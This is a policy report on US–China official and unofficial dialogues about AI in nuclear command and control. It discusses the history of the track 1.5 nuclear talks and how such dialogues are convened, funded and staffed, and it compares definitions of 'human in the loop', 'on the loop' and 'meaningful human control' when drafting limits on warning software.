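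| Will leaders promise never to delegate the launch decision? | Track 1 | Only governments can promise, and the idea is simple | To track 2 if the two sides turn out to read the promise differently |
| Which uses of AI in warning and targeting should be off limits? | Track 2 | An official proposal could look like a concession or a trap | To track 1.5 when experts from both countries support the same few limits |
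| How would each side react to a false warning from software? (scenario exercise) | Track 2 | The cases are hypothetical, and the work should continue through a freeze | To track 1 when an exercise exposes the need for a new procedure |
| How will one government alert the other to an AI incident? (alert protocol) | Track 1 | Governments must name the offices that send and receive alerts | To track 2 for practice cases on what counts as an incident |
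| How should engineers test decision-support software? (test standards) | Track 2, with technical specialists | They can compare methods on unclassified models | To track 1 when governments are ready to use the methods on their own systems |
| Where does each country actually use AI in NC3? | Track 1 | The facts are secret | To track 2 if officials refuse, so that experts can draft a general form of disclosure |

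Disclosure of how governments actually use AI in their nuclear systems is the hardest topic to assign to officials or experts, because the experts who want to discuss it lack the facts and the officials who have them are reluctant to share. A government could still describe its safeguards in general terms without waiting for a negotiation, as the United States did with its coded locks in 1962. Experts could help by working out which facts would reassure a rival and which would help it plan an attack.

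The right channel for a question also changes with time. In May 2026, Chinese scholars proposed communication mechanisms for AI incidents, scenario exercises and talks on terminology, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that by late September the Chinese and US governments had agreed to set up an incident channel. Starting the alert protocol with experts would have been reasonable before that agreement.

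MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would give test standards to government specialists rather than outside experts. The specialists would compare testing methods and safeguards in regular meetings, without trading concessions. Such meetings would let officials explore ideas as well as bargain, but only if both sides sent people with similar expertise. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. For nuclear decision support, specialists outside government have the further advantage that nobody will mistake their example for a real system.

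Experts should not decide alone when a question is ready for officials. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six participants in unofficial AI talks, to rate twelve topics for an official dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful about almost every topic. Kimmel recruited both groups largely through personal contacts, so the poll is weak evidence. But former negotiators have seen more proposals fail, and their caution is worth hearing before experts hand a question to officials.

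### Do experts always go first?

In *Taking Stock*, Lewis Dunn, a former American arms control official, proposes that track 1.5 participants exchange views and explore options, then pass the results to track 1. Officials there would confirm any assurances and try to agree on specific actions. US–China talks on nuclear weapons have been less orderly than this.

Leaders have often moved first, with poor results. Roberts counts three false starts, which followed high-level agreements in 1991, 1996 and 2006 to hold official nuclear talks. The 2006 agreement led to one meeting at the Pentagon, in April 2008. China then broke off the process over American arms sales to Taiwan, as China-US Focus recounts.

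In 2010 the Obama administration proposed official talks with China on "strategic stability", and participants in the unofficial dialogues took up the topic at once. They found that Americans used the phrase to mean a balance in which neither country has a reason to use nuclear weapons or to race for more of them, while the Chinese meant the whole relationship, including American acceptance of China's rise. Chinese participants explained that they had not fully understood what Obama was inviting them to discuss. More expert work beforehand would have exposed the misunderstanding, though it might not have changed Beijing's answer.

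Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar, makes a similar complaint about 2020, when the United States pressed China to join its negotiations with Russia on New START. The treaty's rules for counting weapons did not fit China's forces, and American specialists had not agreed on new ones. When reporters asked how the wider arrangement would work, the US envoy declined to give details. Li thinks experts from both countries should have discussed the idea before Washington issued the invitation.

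The commitment to human control is a better precedent for officials going first. The United States made the commitment in 2022, and RSIS (2024) notes that an American official urged China to match it in May 2024. Biden and Xi issued their joint statement that November. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes a track 2 dialogue with Tsinghua University in which both sides agreed, before the Geneva talks, that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. This understanding may have helped in Beijing, but Washington already had a policy. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. The two governments still had to negotiate the timing and context of the announcement.

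Official and expert talks have sometimes run in parallel. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) dates this practice in US–China nuclear relations to the late 1980s and credits the exchanges with helping during the 1994–96 negotiations on a comprehensive test ban. On AI, DefenseScoop (2024) reported that an unofficial group discussed autonomous weapons and nuclear command in Thailand in the same month as the Geneva talks. Official work on a topic can also displace unofficial discussion of it. During the Obama years, the track 1.5 participants dropped the protection of nuclear materials as a regular topic because their governments were already so active on it.

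For most of the period from 2004 to 2019, the track 1.5 dialogue took the place of official talks, which barely existed. The Pentagon spent about $5 million on 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The Beijing meetings grew from 29 participants to more than 80, including generals, diplomats and weapons scientists. Americans explained how inspectors verify arms reductions, and China's leading nuclear scientist gave a briefing on the modernisation of its arsenal. Roberts, who took part in most of the meetings, considers the process a success, but says one of its disappointments was that the two sides never agreed on the main risks or how to reduce them.

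### Can unofficial talks become an excuse?

A government can use unofficial talks to avoid official ones, learning the other side's thinking and appearing cooperative without accepting any obligations. This happened in the U.S.-China track 1.5 dialogue. After repeated American requests for official talks, Chinese participants began to say that the existing meetings worked so well that official talks were unnecessary. The Americans strongly disagreed. The United States offered a detailed briefing on its 2010 nuclear policy review only through official channels, and China declined it. In 2019 the Pentagon agency that paid for the dialogue ended its support, partly to show that the United States would not accept it as a permanent alternative to official talks.

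The usual reply is that Beijing had other reasons to refuse official talks. Chinese participants said their government expected these talks to bring pressure for more openness about its forces, and that it did not want nuclear weapons to dominate the relationship. It also saw little point in discussing strategic stability when the two arsenals were so unequal. By the mid-2010s several Chinese participants openly favoured official talks, and Roberts reports that the Communist Party rejected what appeared to be the unanimous advice of its experts.

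Ending the dialogue did not bring China into official talks either. The two countries did not hold even informal nuclear talks of this kind again until 2024, and in the meantime evidence emerged of a large Chinese build-up. Relations were deteriorating anyway, so this is not conclusive, but it counts against the idea that closing an unofficial channel forces a government into an official one. Chinese experts made a fair point in 2020 when they said the American wish for official talks had got in the way of meetings that benefited both countries.

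Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, thinks nobody can establish whether the unofficial US-China meetings brought official talks any closer. He also notes that long-standing ties between American and Russian experts did not stop relations between their governments from collapsing. In his view, unofficial dialogues should be "neither sideshows to, nor substitutes for" official ones, and should work openly towards them.

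The White House said in September 2026 that a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Governments could still use it for the easier subjects and leave AI in nuclear warning and decision support to scholars indefinitely. Organisers can make this harder by agreeing at the start what the experts will deliver, which office will receive it and when they will ask for a reply.

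## Setting up and running an expert dialogue

Somebody has to convene an expert dialogue and raise the money for it. Two long-running US–China dialogues show what this involves. The first, on nuclear strategy, met from 2004 to 2019 as a track 1.5 process. The second, on AI and national security, has met since October 2019 as a track 2 process. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs the second dialogue with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) counts 14 rounds by June 2026.

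### The partner institution

The choice of partner largely determines who attends from the other country and whom they can brief afterwards. For the nuclear dialogue, the Americans worked with two Chinese think tanks. Santoro and Gromoll describe the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies as affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association as affiliated with the Foreign Ministry. The foundation also arranged for American participants to meet senior generals and diplomats, according to Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who wrote a chapter of the volume Roberts edited.

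A university is further from the armed forces but can still be well connected. In the Brookings Institution's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao Qian of CISS recalls that Tsinghua hosted a session on AI at an international forum in July 2019. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and the first round of talks took place that October.

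Conveners can also bring in a mediator from a third country. The Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank, organises a dialogue on strategic security with Inter Mediate, a British organisation that mediates in international crises. Their third round, in Beijing on 16–17 December 2025, covered deterrence, crisis prevention and the effect of AI on nuclear security (CUSEF, 2025). Neither side is likely to suspect a British mediator of working for the other, but one may have fewer contacts in Washington than an American institute.

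Critics object that Chinese participants in such talks are not independent. Many work for institutions tied to the state, and none can stray far from official policy in front of foreigners. Conveners reply that these participants are valuable partly because they are close to government. A scholar with no official ties might speak more freely, but could say little about what Beijing was considering and would have no officials to report back to. The Americans heard about China's 2008 review of its no-first-use policy because the Chinese participants knew about it. The American side was not fully independent either. The Pentagon paid for the meetings, and US officials had a say beforehand in their timing, substance and the messages to convey.

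The reply is convincing about information but less convincing about experts' influence on their own governments. China's leaders rejected their experts' advice to open official nuclear talks, and one Chinese participant complained that Beijing "was not listening to us". A well-connected delegation may also come only to repeat the official position. A good test is whether its members ever disagree with one another in front of the other side, as the Chinese nuclear experts eventually did.

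Some Americans also suspected that China learned more from the nuclear dialogue than the United States did. Santoro and Gromoll concede that the Americans disclosed more, but most of it was already public. China publishes so little about its nuclear forces that what its experts said was often available nowhere else.

### The sponsor

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon agency that works against weapons of mass destruction, paid for nearly all of the nuclear dialogue. Government money helped attract senior officials. DTRA also funded research between meetings, so American analysts could study a topic raised in one round and bring something new to the next. Roberts credits this research with much of the progress in the middle years and thinks the failure to continue it contributed to the later decline. But a government sponsor can use the dialogue as a bargaining chip,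 and DTRA eventually did.

Private donors are less exposed to this pressure. Brookings names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders of the AI dialogue, which has now continued under three US administrations. But donors have their own causes. At a public event on the dialogue in January 2025, Colin Kahl, who headed the American delegation, stressed that Brookings was independent. Andrew Forrest, the Australian businessman who founded Minderoo, then used his welcoming remarks to promote the slogan "no harm to citizens".

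The China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF), based in Hong Kong, supports the Grandview–Inter Mediate dialogue, and its president moderated several panels at the December 2025 meeting. A sponsor who also chairs sessions can steer the discussion, so keeping the two roles separate is safer.

### Participants

Talks on AI in nuclear command need people who understand nuclear strategy, people who have worked in a command system and people who build software. The nuclear dialogue did well on the first two. By its middle years, China's generals, diplomats and weapons scientists were meeting American officials from three departments, former four-star commanders and negotiators who had dealt with Russia. Retired commanders are especially useful on human control, because they know how much checking a crew can do when there is little time. But they may know little about software introduced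 after they left.

Engineers have been harder to find. When the nuclear dialogue turned to cyber and space weapons, Roberts found few Americans who had thought about them in relation to China. China had deep technical expertise on some issues, but it seemed confined to very small groups. The dialogue made even less progress on AI. Yao lists it among the topics discussed, but Li Bin says it got little or no attention. Both could be right if AI was on the agenda but nobody in the room could discuss it in depth.

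The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is better placed, since AI is its subject. Kahl is a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and other members specialise in war games, cyber security and AI governance. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025) records that nearly 40 members met in Munich in February 2025.

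Yet none of the five members who publicly presented the work in January 2025 was introduced as an engineer. One of them, Dong Ting of Tsinghua, joined in 2023 and found that everyone agreed governments must manage the risks of AI but could not say exactly which risks. Some of the risks they discussed were older cyber problems that AI made worse. Five panellists are weak evidence about a group of 40, and experts on any new technology might have had the same trouble. But an engineer who had tested decision-support software could have helped to separate the old problems from the new ones and to judge which proposed safeguards are practical.

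Security rules also deter technical people. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories ran an exchange programme from 1996 until 1998, when the United States stopped it after a congressional committee alleged that China had stolen American technology. Engineers at AI companies may expect similar suspicion if they meet Chinese counterparts to discuss military software. Conveners can reduce that risk by inviting academic or retired engineers and using only public examples.

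### Confidentiality and serving officials

The nuclear dialogue met behind closed doors. At the start of each meeting the organisers reminded participants that they were speaking in a private capacity and that nobody should quote them by name. American officials repeated this before presenting their own papers. The two sides agreed on a brief news release, and the American organisers later put short summaries online.

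Non-attribution lets people try out an idea without having to defend it in public. It also protects governments. In the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the AI dialogue, says that governments have "total deniability" and can adopt some of the results or walk away. But non-attribution also prevents outsiders from checking what participants later claim to have achieved. Much of what is known about the nuclear dialogue comes from people who helped to run it.

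Organisers also have to decide when to tell the public about a meeting. Participants in the Thailand talks of May 2024, part of a continuing series, gave a reporter a preview. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes them as influential experts with close government ties. News of the March 2024 nuclear meeting in Shanghai came out only three months after it took place. Early publicity can show sponsors and officials that work is under way, but it also gives each government time to tell its delegation what to say. Announcing later is usually safer for a subject as sensitive as nuclear command.

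Serving officials can start as observers. Officers from China's nuclear missile force stayed away from the first meetings. From 2009 they sat against the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they came to the table and presented papers, some of which gave the Americans valuable insights into how the force operates. Observing let the officers judge the risks before they took part, and let the organisers involve them without asking Beijing for a major decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is considering a similar step for its unofficial "fail-safe" talks with Chinese experts on preventing accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use (NTI, 2026). Its plans for raising the talks to track 1.5 included American participation in an arms control forum hosted by China's defence ministry.

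### Frequency and place

Both dialogues met often enough for the same people to get to know each other. Santoro and Gromoll estimate it took three to five years to build the confidence needed for frank discussion. The AI dialogue has averaged about two rounds a year. Ryan Hass, one of its American members, says progress has been "very jagged", with several meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by one that achieves a lot. A sponsor who judges each meeting separately may give up too early, although a long run of unproductive meetings is still a bad sign.

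When the nuclear dialogue met in Beijing, the Americans had access to more officials and officers. The meetings in Hawaii, where both sides had jet lag, were less formal, included a larger share of academics and spent more time on concepts and scenarios. Roberts thinks the process worked best when meetings alternated between the two places. Brookings and CISS have met in third countries, and online during the pandemic. They held their twelfth round on the sidelines of the annual Munich Security Conference, which many security experts attend anyway. Meeting in a third country also means that neither delegation needs a visa from the other's country, but the delegations lose the chance to see officials in Washington or Beijing.

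### Scenario exercises and written work

For years both sides in the nuclear dialogue spent most of their time explaining their positions. Santoro found that they made little effort to solve problems, except occasionally in tabletop exercises, where participants play roles in an imagined crisis. Players have to decide how to respond to the crisis, which they cannot do just by reciting policy. Role-playing and small groups also got the Chinese participants to speak more freely. In 2020 Chinese experts asked for more tabletop exercises.

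An exercise on AI might use fictional software so that nobody would need to describe a real system. Each team would receive a warning from the software and contradictory reports from other sources. The organisers could then compare what each team checked, whom it contacted and how it interpreted the other's silence.

Written work preserves what a meeting has achieved. Lewis Dunn, the former arms control official, thinks the nuclear dialogue often failed to build on earlier agreement and kept returning to the same complaints. For example, American and Chinese experts gave parallel briefings on missile defence but never did a joint analysis. One exception was a 2012 joint study of the long-term relationship, which Dunn edited. Santoro recommends commissioning more studies with authors from both countries, so that each meeting has a proposal to examine. Edelman also sees a practical need for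 this work, because serving officials have no time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of each issue.

The Brookings–Tsinghua group has written more for the public. It published a glossary in August 2024 and policy proposals in September 2026, and its members have published signed essays side by side. In one set, Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides a military crisis involving AI into four phases: what starts it, what the system does, what damage results and how states respond. There is no accepted way to estimate how likely such crises are, so Sisson suggests that governments might instead rank the problems by how many scenarios could cause them or how soon the technology will be ready.

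In his reply, Kahl pointed out that outsiders can hardly tell whether a drone or satellite contains AI, which makes any agreement hard to verify. He suggested that the two countries exchange their principles for testing military AI, without sharing code. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua scholar, replied that he preferred to start with technologies close to deployment while watching for others that might suddenly mature. He also argued that technical schemes would not produce stability without political trust. A single agreed text would probably have hidden some of these differences. Signed essays show officials where the two sides' experts disagree, though they carry less weight than a joint recommendation.

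### What the nuclear dialogue taught

Participants from both countries say they learned a lot. Yao thinks the meetings improved the advice both governments received. After several rounds, the Americans stopped questioning whether China's no-first-use policy was genuine, although they still doubted it would hold in extreme circumstances. Roberts came to see Chinese nuclear strategy as coherent and carefully considered, whereas many Americans knew only a few official slogans about it.

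The Americans also learned why one of their main reassurances had failed. They had told China that their missile defences were "not pointed at China" and were not intended to stop a large attack. But Chinese strategists planned to retaliate with the few missiles that survived an American first strike, and even a limited defence might stop those.

On Taiwan, each side expected the other to have to decide whether to escalate, and each believed it had more at stake, which would make its threats more credible. If both governments thought this way in a real crisis, each might wait for the other to back down. AI could cause similar misunderstandings. For instance, a government might promise that software will never order a launch, while its rival worries more about software that exaggerates a warning.

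Candour sometimes backfired. The Americans said they were worried that China kept nuclear and conventional missiles at the same sites, because an attack on one type could look like an attack on the other. The Chinese replied that this concern made them more confident in the arrangement, presumably because they thought the uncertainty would deter an attack. Experts who tell a rival which uses of AI worry them most should expect that the rival may see an advantage in those uses.

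What participants learned did not necessarily change policy. Roberts says the United States did not revise its assurances to China in light of these findings. He judges the dialogue favourably, partly because it informed officials on both sides and trained younger experts, though he briefly helped to organise it himself. Santoro, who also helped to run it, leaves open whether it was more than a "talk shop".

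### How dialogues fail

Repetition is usually the first sign that a dialogue is in trouble. In the last years of the nuclear dialogue, Chinese participants were still making the same arguments about arms control as in the 1990s. Some repetition is unavoidable because newcomers need the background. Roberts also blames the American side's lack of new analysis. Organisers can check whether each meeting begins with the previous one's unanswered questions or with another statement of national positions.

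Relying on the same few people causes a different problem. They come to trust one another, but their understanding may not spread, and it is lost when they retire. China brought many young people and new institutions into the field during the dialogue. The United States replaced experts who left but did not add more, and about as many American institutions worked on the subject in 2020 as 20 years earlier. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) also argues for wider participation in US–China talks on AI. The best compromise is probably to keep a core of regulars and reserve some places at each meeting for younger specialists and engineers.

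Travel restrictions can keep participants away from a dialogue. As relations worsened after 2017, Chinese participants found it harder to get American visas. Border officials harassed several of them at US airports, Yao writes, and those who got in faced new security restrictions. American sanctions also hit some of the organisations that usually took part. It is unclear whether the missile force's officers missed the 2019 meeting because of immigration problems or in protest at the sanctions. Li Bin wants governments to state publicly that such dialogues are legal and useful, which would reassure people who fear for their careers. Until governments do this, the simplest remedy is to meet in a third country.

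Sponsors usually withdraw only after earlier warnings. China had not hosted a Beijing meeting since 2017, and its delegations to Hawaii were becoming less senior. DTRA had decided in 2019 to withdraw its support. It gave the Chinese organisers until March 2020 to reschedule, and formally ended the dialogue when they did not. China's refusal of official talks was one reason. The agency also thought that each meeting was producing fewer useful insights, and it wanted to spend the money on dialogues with allies and partners. At a joint review in September 2020, Chinese participants mostly blamed the decline on the Trump administration's combative approach. But Roberts had noticed the limits of the process as early as 2009, when the experts had identified many misperceptions that leaders showed little interest in correcting.

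Detailed nuclear discussion resumed in March 2024 at a much smaller, two-day meeting in a Shanghai hotel, described in Reuters' *US and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years* (2024). About half a dozen Americans attended, including former officials, and the Chinese delegation of scholars and analysts included several former PLA officers. The State Department knew about the meeting but took no part.

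The Americans asked whether China would use or threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese delegates said it would not, because they were convinced China could win without them. This was only partly reassuring, since the question assumed that China was losing. The Pentagon had concluded the previous October that China would consider nuclear use if a conventional defeat in Taiwan threatened Communist Party rule. There were no official talks in which officials could press for an authoritative answer. Santoro, who organised the American side, said both delegations were frustrated but wanted to continue. When he discussed the dialogue with Japanese experts in January 2026, the two countries still had different priorities on arms control, risk reduction and transparency, according to JIIA's *CDAST Roundtable on U.S.-China Nuclear and Strategic Issues* (2026).

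## Agreeing on what human control means

Two governments can sign the same sentence about human control while each believes that its current practice complies. The phrase "human control" does not specify which parts of the process people must control, what they must do there, or how much they need to know. Su and colleagues found that no state had fully spelled out which actions must be left to humans.

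Even specialists restate the US–China commitment of November 2024 in ways that change its scope. Biden and Xi committed to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a June 2026 CISS collection, Sun Chenghao writes that they agreed nuclear weapons themselves should always be under human control. Sun may not have intended any difference, but control over a weapon could also include its storage, targeting and delivery.

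### Four phrases and one alarm

Suppose warning software combines satellite and radar data and reports a probable missile attack. An officer at the warning centre is responsible for the report, which goes to the national leader. The officer's job would differ under each of four common phrases for human control.

**Human in the loop** means that a system cannot act until a person approves. The software prepares a report, which reaches the leader only after an officer releases it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), the phrase has historically meant that people check and analyse the command system's information, deal with technical faults and decide whether to launch. But an officer who approved the report within seconds, without looking at the radar data, would also be in the loop.

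**Human on the loop** means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The software alerts the leader directly, and the officer can withdraw the alert. The most important practical difference is what happens if the officer hesitates. With a human in the loop, hesitation holds the alert back, which helps if it is false and wastes minutes if it is real, whereas with a human on the loop the alert goes through. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground might prefer this arrangement, and could still call it human control because the leader makes the final decision.

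The term **meaningful human control** comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The American experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue define it in a glossary published by Brookings (2024) as requiring operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful. The weapon must also be properly designed and tested, and its operators trained. By this standard, the officer would need to see the satellite and radar readings separately and know what mistakes the software tends to make. Negotiators would have to adapt the definition, however, because a warning officer must judge whether an attack is real, not whether it is lawful.

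**Appropriate levels of human judgment** is the Pentagon's standard for autonomous weapons. Its supporters object that "in the loop" suggests a person guiding a weapon from launch to impact, which is rarely possible. The directive does not set a level. If the same standard applied to the alarm, any of the arrangements above could pass, as long as the Pentagon thought it appropriate.

The United States has a stricter rule for nuclear weapons. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the country to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. A Chinese negotiator who knew only the Pentagon directive would therefore underestimate the American commitment, and an American who assumed that "human control" always means a human in the loop could overestimate China's.

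### How much of the process a pledge covers

The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would permit full automation of every step before that decision. The wording that France, the United Kingdom and the United States adopted in 2022 also covers actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision, so people would have to take part in assessing any warning of an attack and in carrying out an order to use the weapons.

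The wider wording also has gaps. Nobody has published a list of the critical actions, so governments might disagree about whether merging satellite and radar data is routine processing or the point when an alarm becomes credible. The text also promises "human control and involvement", which Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, describe as open to interpretation. For example, an officer who only received a copy of the software's report would arguably be involved.

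Governments may also disagree about what the command system includes. The American definition of NC3 covers the whole infrastructure, from warning satellites to command posts, whereas Su and colleagues report that the Chinese term refers primarily to software and applications. If both governments promised to keep people in charge of every NC3 function, Americans would expect the promise to cover radars and warning satellites, but Chinese officials might apply it only to command software.

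The evidence for the Chinese usage is thin. Su and colleagues take it from a 2024 study by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, which is part of the US Air Force. Negotiators should ask their Chinese counterparts what they mean by the term, or avoid the problem by naming functions, since "assessing a missile warning" is harder to misread than "NC3".

### The glossaries

American and Chinese scientists had already faced this problem with nuclear terms. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had been meeting with the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control for almost 20 years when the two groups decided to write a glossary in 2006. Even with interpreters and bilingual members, they often found that they understood a correctly translated term differently.

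The Chinese group drew up the first list, and the teams worked on it by email and in joint meetings until November 2007. The resulting book, the National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, has about 1,000 terms. Most needed only a matching translation. Some had one meaning in one language and several in the other, so the teams wrote a common definition for them. Others had several meanings within one language, for example one among soldiers and another among diplomats, and the teams recorded the variations. When the two sides could not agree, they wanted to at least understand how each used the term.

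The National Academies credit this project with leading to an official glossary, which the P5 governments completed in 2015 under China's leadership. They submitted another edition as a working paper for the next NPT review conference (P5, 2021). The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016) notes that the official glossary concentrates on technical vocabulary, such as testing, monitoring and the production of nuclear material. Some people considered the effort a distraction, though Rose Gottemoeller, then the senior US arms control official, thought it necessary. Experts cannot settle the meaning of "human control" by consulting reference works, as they can with technical terms, because it depends on how much automation each government wants.

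The Brookings–Tsinghua group had the same difficulty with AI. Its members found early on that without shared definitions they could not understand each other's views precisely (Brookings 2025). They set up a working group in August 2023. By September they had 25 overlapping entries and were planning a joint glossary, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). In August 2024 they published two parallel glossaries instead, one by each country's experts. At the Munich round in February 2025 they proposed 20 more terms about AI risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

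Neither glossary is official. The American experts took many definitions from Pentagon documents but warn that government policy takes precedence over their definitions. The Chinese team included two retired senior colonels and two scholars from a military university, so its entries are probably a fair guide to how Chinese specialists think. Three entries matter most for nuclear command.

- **Meaningful human control.** Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) notes that this is a scholars' concept and not an official military term. The Chinese experts take it to mean that people confirm the system's work at critical points, such as before a strike, and do not rely exclusively on sensors or AI. Their definition concentrates on when a person must step in, and the American one on what the person must know. An officer who confirmed every alarm at the right moment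 but did not understand the software would clearly fail the American test and might pass the Chinese one.

- **Controllability.** The Chinese experts treat "human control" as another name for this. It requires human judgment throughout an AI system's development and use, so that people can direct, supervise, suspend or terminate what the system does. A human on the loop could meet this requirement. "Human control" in the Chinese glossary can therefore be less demanding than "meaningful human control", which requires confirmation. The American experts define controllability as the ability to understand, regulate and manage an AI system's decision-making and output.

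- **Loss of control.** For the Americans this means that people are unable to direct or oversee a system. The definition in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) also includes a system that fails to pursue the goals people intended. If warning software invented a missile track and the officer caught the mistake, Chinese experts could call it a loss of control while Americans called it a fault that people had controlled. The two governments would need to settle this before promising to tell each other about such cases.

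Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Chinese entry on loss of control, also suggests borrowing two tests from international law for deciding when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it funds or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. In the case of the alarm, a military that had designed the warning software and planned its use would have overall control of the software, but it would have effective control of the alert only if a person had ordered that alert. The comparison is loose, since software is not an armed group, but it separates control over a system as a whole from control over a single action.

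Neither of the 2024 glossaries defines NC3, human in the loop or human on the loop, which is their biggest omission for nuclear talks. The experts could add these terms next. They have already broken a process into steps under the heading "chain of decision". The American version follows Pentagon doctrine on finding, identifying and validating targets. In the Chinese version, an AI system identifies and verifies the target, receives limited authority under human supervision and has its decision reviewed. Both versions describe conventional targeting, but the same step-by-step method would work for nuclear command.

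### Turning the principle into a specification

Sun proposes a similar approach to nuclear risk in the CISS collection, where he suggests breaking nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into individual steps and looking for the risks in each. He considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on red lines within NC3.

Experts could do this in four steps. They would list the functions in the decision chain, set a limit on what software may do in each, name the person responsible, and state what information and time that person must have. For the last step they could draw on a 2024 UN report about autonomous weapons, which Su and colleagues summarise. States told the UN that operators need to understand the system and the situation they are using it in. Operators should also be able to exercise judgement, limit the system's tasks, change its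 mission and shut it down.

The table shows how the result might look for an imaginary nuclear-armed state.

| Function | Most that software may do | Person responsible | Information and time required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and combine sensor data | Work alone under supervision | Head of the warning centre | The separate readings and a record of known faults; continuous access |
| Assess whether an attack is under way | Suggest an answer | Duty officer | The reasons for the suggestion; time to compare two independent sources |
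| Alert the leader | Prepare the message | Senior warning officer | The duty officer's view and any disagreement with the software; time to question the officer |
| Propose responses | Draft and compare options | Senior military adviser | The assumptions behind each option; time to reject or rewrite them |
| Decide on nuclear use | Nothing | National leader | What is confirmed and what is in doubt; time to consult and to choose to wait |
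| Carry out the order | Transmit and authenticate messages | Commander of the forces | Proof that the order is genuine; time to confirm it |

The table turns a general promise into questions that a government can answer. For example, it requires the duty officer to have time to compare two independent sources, which a promise to keep a human in the loop does not. It also puts a person between the assessment and the alert. The Arms Control Association recommends this kind of "firebreak", in which governments separate early-warning systems from those that authorise nuclear use, and a person has to carry results from one to the other.

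Time will be the hardest part of the specification to fill in, because the minimum times for each step could add up to more than the warning time a missile attack allows. The specification would then have to state which check to shorten or skip. One answer is to send the warning to the leader marked as unconfirmed, so that nobody mistakes an unfinished check for a completed one. Governments that plan to launch on warning will have the most trouble finding enough time, and experts should raise the problem with them early.

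The names in the third column will vary by country. In India, for instance, a political council authorises nuclear use and an executive council advises it. But countries could compare the functions and the limits on software without describing the software. They would also have to consider systems outside the table. The Arms Control Association warns that AI used to plan conventional attacks might not account for the danger of hitting an enemy's nuclear command posts. Such software could help start a crisis even if every officer in the nuclear chain did the job properly.

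Officials may not be ready for this much detail. Sun thinks the two governments should deepen their shared principles on military matters before starting substantive military talks or technical cooperation. Meanwhile, scholars and retired officers could complete the table for an imaginary country to see where they disagree without exposing a real system.

### Should the commitment stay vague?

Vague wording makes agreement quicker. Even the short Biden–Xi statement took more than a year. If it had named specific functions, both militaries would have had to approve each line, and the text might have revealed something about their systems. General wording also gives governments room to adapt as technology changes, and some insist on it. In the UN debate on autonomous weapons, Russia argued it was inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement". The United Kingdom said involvement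 should depend on the weapon and the circumstances.

The drawback is that each government can justify almost any arrangement. One could automate every step before the leader's approval, another could have officers check each step, and both could claim to have kept the same promise. If a government learned during a crisis that its rival's software alerted the leader directly, it might conclude the rival had broken its promise, while the rival believed it had done nothing wrong. Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object to the principle itself because they fear it makes nuclear use seem legitimate as long as a person orders it.

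The two governments had agreed on very little about nuclear weapons, so it was reasonable to accept vague wording in their first statement. Vague wording is harder to defend in a second statement, because the governments would learn nothing new about each other by repeating the same sentence. Negotiators could be more specific without writing a full technical code. They could name two or three functions that must have a human in the loop and, as the scientists did in 2008, record any terms on which they still differ.

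### Why a human in the loop is not enough

A more basic criticism is that even a precise rule about human control may not prevent an accident. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that an officer may trust the software too much, or too little to act on a real warning. They conclude that promises to keep humans in the loop offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless governments also limit the probability of an accidental launch.

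Saltini and Pan model their proposal on the regulation of nuclear power stations. American regulators once relied mainly on prescribing safety features. Later they also set measurable goals, including keeping the chance of a large radioactive release from a reactor accident below one in a million per year. Saltini and Pan suggest a limit of one in 10 million per year for an accidental nuclear launch. Each country could choose its own combination of people and machines to meet that limit.

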